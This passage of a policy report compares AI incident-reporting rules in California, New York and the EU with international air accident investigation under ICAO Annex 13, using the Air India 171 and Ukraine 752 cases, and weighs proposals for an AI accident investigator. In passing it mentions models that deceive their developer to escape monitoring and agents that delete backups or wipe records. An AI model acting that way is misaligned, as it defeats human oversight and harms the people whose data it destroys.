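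California's definition is narrower than the EU's in most respects. It covers the theft of model weights or loss of control over a model if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Spanish caller's death would probably not qualify, because the agent made a fatal mistake while performing its assigned task. But unlike Article 73 of the EU Act, California's law also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

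A Californian incident report need only give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company does not have to include logs, and the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand them.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Foreign authorities are not on that list, and New York's law has no procedure for sending reports abroad. From 2027 the Californian office will publish an annual anonymised summary. Anyone abroad can read it, but it is unlikely to help with a particular case.

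The simplest way for a European regulator to see an incident report filed with California is to ask the company for it. California's confidentiality rules restrict what the state discloses, so they do not stop a developer from sending the same information to EU regulators.

### The OECD's common format

A report written for one authority is more useful to another if both describe incidents in the same way. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The criteria include what happened, when and where, how severe the harm was, who suffered it, and what the AI system was doing.

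As Ezell and colleagues note, the OECD also separates an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which "could plausibly lead" to an incident. If a dispatcher had noticed the agent's mistake and sent an ambulance in time, the OECD would call the event a hazard, and Article 73 would generally not require a report.

A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* reports that the Commission wants to align its monitoring with the OECD's framework. This would make incidents easier to count and compare across countries. The framework standardises only how incidents are described, so an authority would still need a legal power or the company's consent to get the underlying logs.

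### Burden, secrecy and overlapping reports

Companies complained that the Act was too burdensome, and the EU partly agreed. The Omnibus attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. These delays are a fair reason to postpone detailed design requirements but a weaker one to postpone log retention, since many providers already generate logs and could keep them for six months without a new standard. The main cost would be storing sensitive data securely, which a small company might find difficult. Postponing log retention along with everything else means that an accident in 2027 may leave no record.

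An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes the opposite complaint about secrecy, arguing that Article 78 fails to separate publishing information from disclosing it confidentially to a regulator, and so lets companies cite trade secrecy to withhold it. The distinction matters because rivals cannot copy information that only a regulator has read. But Article 21 addresses much of the objection by requiring the provider to hand over the logs and the authority to treat them as confidential. Companies have stronger grounds for citing trade secrecy against each other, since the Act expressly protects it when a model developer has to help another firm that has turned the developer's system into a high-risk one.

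Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. According to act legal, the Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an injured person's lawyer could still try to obtain the report and use the facts in it.

Overlapping duties are a more practical problem. A&O Shearman notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover reports under Article 55. The emergency-call company could have to file a report under each. If the agent had also leaked callers' data, the emergency services might have to notify data protection regulators too.

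The Act removes some of this duplication. If a provider of a system for one of the listed uses already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman gives the example of banks, which already report major technology failures under financial law and would add an AI Act report only for something like discriminatory lending. The AI Office's central role also spares some providers from reporting the same incident to several national authorities. A single form that met every deadline would help more, but the EU and the American states would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

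## Air accident investigation: how states share flight recorder data

Governments already have a system for sharing accident records across borders that does not require a suspected crime. When an airliner crashes outside the country where it was built, investigators from that country normally join the inquiry and help read the flight recorders, which store flight data and cockpit audio. Several proposals for investigating AI accidents borrow from this system.

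The rules come from the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation. Article 26 obliges a country to hold an inquiry into a serious accident to a foreign aircraft on its territory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains Annex 13, which dates from 1951 and sets out the procedure for accident investigations in general. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

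### Who leads and who takes part

The country where an accident happens, called the State of Occurrence, leads the investigation unless it delegates the work. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary of the current edition, lists four other kinds of state that may each send an accredited representative: the states where the aircraft is registered, where its operator is based, where the company responsible for its design is based, and where it was built. One country can have several of these roles, as happened after Air India flight 171 crashed in Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025.

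| Role under Annex 13 | Country for Air India 171 | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | India | Leads the investigation and holds the wreckage and recorders |
| State of Registry and State of the Operator | India | A representative, if another country leads |
| State of Design and State of Manufacture | United States | A representative, with company engineers as advisers |
| States whose citizens died | Britain, Portugal and Canada | An expert, who may visit the site, see facts approved for release and receive the final report |

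An accredited representative can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all relevant evidence and attend the flight recorder readouts. The representative may not publish anything about the investigation without the lead state's consent. Manufacturers therefore contribute what they know about the aircraft without running an inquiry whose result could cost them a lot of money.

ICAO's *Delay in read out* says the lead state must arrange for the recorders to be read "without delay". Not every country has a laboratory that can do this. Jordan's investigators have none, so they ask for help from whichever state they think suitable, according to CARC, the country's aviation regulator. An airline's ordinary playback equipment is not good enough, because the laboratory may have to take apart a badly damaged recorder. CARC also wants the manufacturer's state present wherever the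 recorder is read, since the data can reveal a fault in the aircraft.

For a prominent accident, the lead state should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. It later sends a draft of the final report to the participating states, which have 30 days to comment and can ask for 60. The lead state should append any comments it rejects to the report. The final report is due within 12 months "if possible", and a state that misses that date must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

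Under Annex 13, if the State of Occurrence neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, one of the other four states can ask to take over and should go ahead if it gets no reply within 30 days.

### When a court may release a cockpit recording

Pilots have to work with a microphone in the cockpit, and their unions accept it partly because the law restricts what anyone can do with the recording. The recording is protected from the moment of the accident, and the protection continues after the final report, according to AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023). Witness statements and other records are protected once investigators take custody of them.

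Each country designates an authority, often a court, to decide whether someone may use a protected record for a purpose other than safety investigation, such as a prosecution. The authority must determine that the benefit of releasing the record outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones, at home and abroad. Under Annex 13, the authority should consider, among other things, why the record exists, what the applicant wants it for, whether the people recorded have consented and whether a de-identified version would be enough. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, would prohibit any use outside safety investigations.

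English judges applied the test twice to the same film. On 22 August 2015 a vintage Hunter jet crashed at the Shoreham air show and killed 11 people. Sussex Police asked the High Court for material gathered by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (the UK AAIB). Flight Safety Foundation recounts that the judges released only the footage from cameras in the cockpit. The cameras were there for private use, so releasing their film was less likely to discourage future witnesses than releasing what the pilot had told investigators. A jury later acquitted the pilot of manslaughter. The local coroner then asked to use the film at the inquests. The High Court refused in 2022 because nobody had produced credible evidence that the safety investigation was deficient. The coroner could rely on the published report, and so had a weaker need for the film than the prosecution.

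Publishing only part of a recording has become riskier. In May 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released a picture of the sound frequencies in a cockpit recording from a cargo plane crash in Louisville. Internet users used AI to reconstruct approximate audio from the picture, according to Value the Markets' *NTSB Halts Public Docket After AI Reconstruction of Private Cockpit Audio* (2026), and the NTSB suspended its public file system.

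### Air India 171

A Boeing 787 had just left Ahmedabad for London when it lost power and hit a medical college, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. The aircraft carried two recorders, each of which stored both flight data and cockpit audio. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025), searchers found the rear recorder on a rooftop on 13 June and the forward one in debris on 16 June. Both reached the bureau's laboratory in Delhi on 24 June. Download cables and an identical recorder unit, which India had borrowed from the US National Transportation Safety Board, had arrived the day before. Investigators moved the forward recorder's memory module into the borrowed unit and recovered about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio. The rear recorder was too badly damaged to read by normal means.

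Investigators read the recorder data 12 days after the crash, following a serious argument between Indian and American officials. Indian officials wanted to examine the recorders at a laboratory in Korwa, in northern India, according to Flying's *U.S., India Officials Spar Over 787 Crash Investigation*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, considered the area unsafe for her staff and had diplomats stop them at Delhi airport before they boarded a military flight. She gave India 48 hours to choose Delhi or Washington for the examination, or lose American support. Rediff's *US-India Tensions Cloud AI 171 Crash Probe* (2025) quotes her as saying her "only goal" was to help India understand the accident.

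Annex 13 gave Homendy's staff the right to attend, but it did not let her choose the laboratory. She could still put pressure on India by withholding equipment and expertise it wanted. India had leverage because it physically held the recorder. When the press reported that a recorder would go to the United States, India's aviation minister replied that it was still in India, according to GDN Online.

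Britain had much less influence, although 53 of its citizens died. It had neither built nor registered the aircraft, so the UK AAIB had only an expert's rights. *UK Regulator Says No Right to Review Air India Crash Probe* (IANS, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK AAIB told bereaved families it had "no entitlement to information on the technical aspects" and could not carry out the review they wanted. The agency's *AAIB Update* (2025) had already explained that only India could release information.

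The preliminary report came out on time. It said that both fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" one second apart, just after take-off, and paraphrased an exchange in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other denied doing so. It did not identify the speakers or explain why the switches had moved. The report prompted speculation about the pilots but gave too little information to settle it. Reuters then reported that early US assessments of the recording pointed to the captain. India's bureau condemned such coverage as irresponsible, and a pilots' federation sent legal notices to Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, DW reported.

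The captain's father asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. In its July 2026 reply, the bureau cited Indian rules that it said impose an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit recordings to any outside committee or the public, according to NDTV's *Draft Report On June 2025 Air India Crash Due In October* (2026). If the bureau reads them correctly, these rules are stricter than Annex 13, which would let a court weigh the request.

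Families of the dead also want the recorder data. One relative told Business Standard (2026) that investigators had released similar information after earlier crashes. This argument is fair for flight data and transcripts, which the NTSB often publishes, but weaker for the audio. The bureau also had some evidence that publicity does harm. *Air India Crash Probe Enters Final Stages After Cockpit Recorder, Psychology Reviews* (Ganapavaram and Chaturvedi, 2026) reported that the bureau told the court that media narratives blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". But leaks and an ambiguous paraphrase had caused that problem, so the remedy was not necessarily complete secrecy. A fuller official transcript might have left less room for rumour.

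Evidence has also gone to the manufacturer's country. *Air India Crash* (IANS, 2026) reports that by late July 2026 investigators had found no fault in the fuel switches' locking mechanism, and that the complete thrust control module was being examined at its maker's plant in Seattle. The government had promised to give the court the draft final report in a sealed cover in early October, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026).

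On 18 November, 17 months after the crash, the Indian government's lawyer told the judges that the investigation was nearly finished, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ahmedabad Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). He asked for another two or three weeks, according to Roy's *Air India crash probe nearing completion*. Other countries have at least 30 days to comment on a draft, so that estimate is realistic only if the bureau had already sent them the draft. The preliminary report of July 2025 is still the latest official account of the accident itself.

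### Ukraine International 752

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days. Under Annex 13, Iran led the investigation even though its own armed forces had caused the crash. Ukraine took part as the state of registry and of the operator, and the United States as the state of design and manufacture. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, was entitled only to appoint an expert.

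Iran recovered both recorders quickly but could not read them. Its aviation authority at first said it would not give them to Boeing or the Americans. It asked France and the United States for equipment, without success. In mid-January an official said the recorders would go to Ukraine, then withdrew the statement. In March Iran told ICAO that it would hand them over within two weeks, but it did not. The pandemic had by then stopped most travel, which explains some of the delay after March but not the earlier delay. French investigators began reading the recorders near Paris on 20 July, 194 days after the crash, and found the data intact.

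No one could compel Iran to move faster. ICAO can audit a country's investigation system and publish its failings, but it cannot seize a recorder or fine a government. The procedure for taking over from a lead state that does nothing would not have helped, because Iran was investigating, though slowly.

The recorders captured the crew's last words and the state of the aircraft. Even if they had been read promptly, they could not have shown why an air defence unit had fired or why Iran had kept its airspace open, which were the main questions. Iran also held the military records that might have explained this. Its final report, in March 2021, blamed a misaligned missile unit and an operator's error. Canada and Ukraine considered the report badly incomplete.

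In January 2024 Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine brought a complaint against Iran before ICAO's governing council. The complaint concerns the use of weapons against a civil aircraft, not the delay in reading the recorders. In March 2025, five years after the crash, the council decided that it had the authority to hear the case, and Iran appealed that decision to the International Court of Justice.

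### Pooling data from ordinary flights

Airlines also share data when nothing has gone wrong, and this is probably the more useful precedent for AI companies. ICAO requires operators of large aircraft to analyse data from routine flights for events such as unstable approaches and hard landings. Many operators then contribute the data to a shared pool. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started one such pool, ASIAS, in 2007, and the non-profit research company MITRE runs it. The airlines' trade association, IATA, has an international pool, and the EU's aviation safety agency has been building a European one, Data4Safety.

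Before the data goes into a pool, the airline or the pool's operator removes the flight number, the exact date and anything else that would identify the crew. The remaining data is mostly numbers, such as speed, height and engine settings, which are still useful without a name attached. De-identification is less reliable for a small airline, because it may be the only one that flies a certain aircraft into a certain airport.

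An airline can use pooled flight data to check whether a problem is widespread. If its crews keep getting ground-proximity warnings near one airport, it can check whether other airlines' crews get them too. If they do, the approach route is a likelier cause than the airline's training. Airlines are willing to let rivals benefit from their data because a crash at one airline also frightens the passengers of others.

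Under US rules, the FAA does not use data from an approved monitoring programme to penalise a pilot or airline, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Inside the airline, usually only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can link a flight to its crew and ask them what happened. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a separate system that NASA has run since 1976. If they do so within ten days and the mistake was unintentional and not criminal, the FAA generally waives the penalty.

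AI companies have nothing as developed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to warn each other about weaknesses and threats, but no neutral body is publicly known to hold de-identified logs of near misses from competing providers. Such logs would be harder to anonymize than airline data, because a chat often identifies its writer even after names are removed. Limiting the pool to agents' tool calls, error messages and permissions would avoid much of this privacy risk, and could still show, for example, that several companies' agents delete backups in the same circumstances.

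### How far the aviation model fits AI

Suppose an AI agent made in San Francisco mistakenly wipes patients' records at a Manchester hospital. The UK AI Security Institute can now ask the company for its logs but has to accept a refusal. Under an AI version of Annex 13, Britain would lead the investigation because the harm happened there. The United States could send a representative, with the company's engineers as advisers, and would have to supply the relevant information it had. Police or patients' lawyers would need an authority's permission to use what the investigators collected.

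A fixed rule for who leads an investigation would prevent some of the duplication seen among European regulators in the DeepSeek case. Participation by the maker's country could help investigators get the provider's change logs and training records. A rule that separates safety investigations from decisions about blame would address companies' fear that a frank report will help someone sue them. That rule should protect engineers' statements and analysis more strongly than the raw log, because otherwise injured people would lose evidence they can now obtain in court.

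The biggest difficulty is who holds the evidence. A flight recorder usually comes down with the aircraft, in the country that will lead the investigation. The hospital's AI logs would probably be with the provider or a cloud company, so Britain would start without the main evidence and depend on the United States to obtain it. A treaty would achieve little unless American law also let the US government compel the provider to produce the logs when nobody suspects a crime. The Stored Communications Act might also need an exception.

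International rules require every large airliner to carry a flight recorder, but not every AI system has an equivalent, and AI providers still mostly decide for themselves what to log and how long to keep it. Flight recordings can be lost too. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Four months later, Congress required recorders that hold 25 hours. Pilots had resisted longer recordings to protect their privacy, even though the recordings contain only what people say at work. Chat logs can contain details of a user's illnesses, marriage and politics, and a provider may have millions of logs unrelated to the accident under investigation.

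It may also be unclear where an AI accident happened, because a single agent might harm people in 30 countries within an hour. Under Annex 13, the state of registry leads the investigation of a crash on the high seas. AI systems have no state of registry, so governments would have to assign one, perhaps the country where the provider has its headquarters. The provider's own government would then be in charge whenever the harm was widespread. Iran's investigation of flight 752, which its own armed forces shot down, shows the risk of letting a government investigate an accident in which it has a strong interest, though a regulator that oversees a private company has less of a conflict of interest than Iran had.

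Rivalry between the United States and China is another obstacle to sharing AI logs. The most capable AI models come from these two countries, and each government regards them as important to national security. Aviation offers some encouragement. After a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, China let the NTSB help recover the cockpit recording at the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. But three years later China had still not published a final report. Boeing also has to explain its designs to foreign regulators before airlines abroad can fly its aircraft, whereas AI companies can usually sell a model abroad without letting a foreign government inspect it. AI companies therefore have more secrets to protect when something goes wrong.

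### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made an early proposal of this kind in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (2016). He called for independent reviews of important algorithms, including investigations after failures, and later proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argued that robots and other autonomous systems should also carry a recorder that continuously stores what they sense and decide, so that an investigator can reconstruct an accident.

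One objection to such a board is that it would face too many cases. ICAO counted fewer than 100 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, while OpenAI alone referred more than 200 users to the police in three months of 2026. An AI board would have to choose a few cases and leave the rest to companies and regulators. This is manageable, since the NTSB also investigates some accidents in far more depth than others. But the board would need to publish its criteria for choosing cases, or critics could accuse it of avoiding powerful companies.

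The United States has tried a similar body for cybersecurity. The government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, bringing together officials and industry experts to study major incidents. In its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company. But the board relied on voluntary cooperation, and critics questioned its independence because some members worked for competitors of the companies under review. It also never examined the SolarWinds hack, the first incident President Biden had told it to review. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The NTSB is better protected because Congress established it by statute and gave it the power to issue subpoenas.

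*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) uses ICAO rather than the NTSB as one of its models. It proposes an international organisation that would check whether each country regulates its AI companies adequately. Other countries could then refuse products that contain AI from a country that failed the check. This would provide some of the enforcement that was missing in Iran. The FAA already does something similar in aviation by barring airlines from adding new services to the United States if their home country's safety oversight falls below ICAO standards.

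Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi (2024) argue in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* that competition between states makes a powerful new institution unlikely, and that governments would do better to strengthen the looser set of bodies they already have. The dispute over the Air India recorders supports their caution, because it arose even though India and the United States were on fairly good terms and had decades-old rules to follow. Britain and the United States could start with a narrower agreement, in which each promised to obtain the relevant logs from its own companies when an AI accident happened in the other country. They could do this without China's consent, but the agreement would not cover logs held in Hangzhou.
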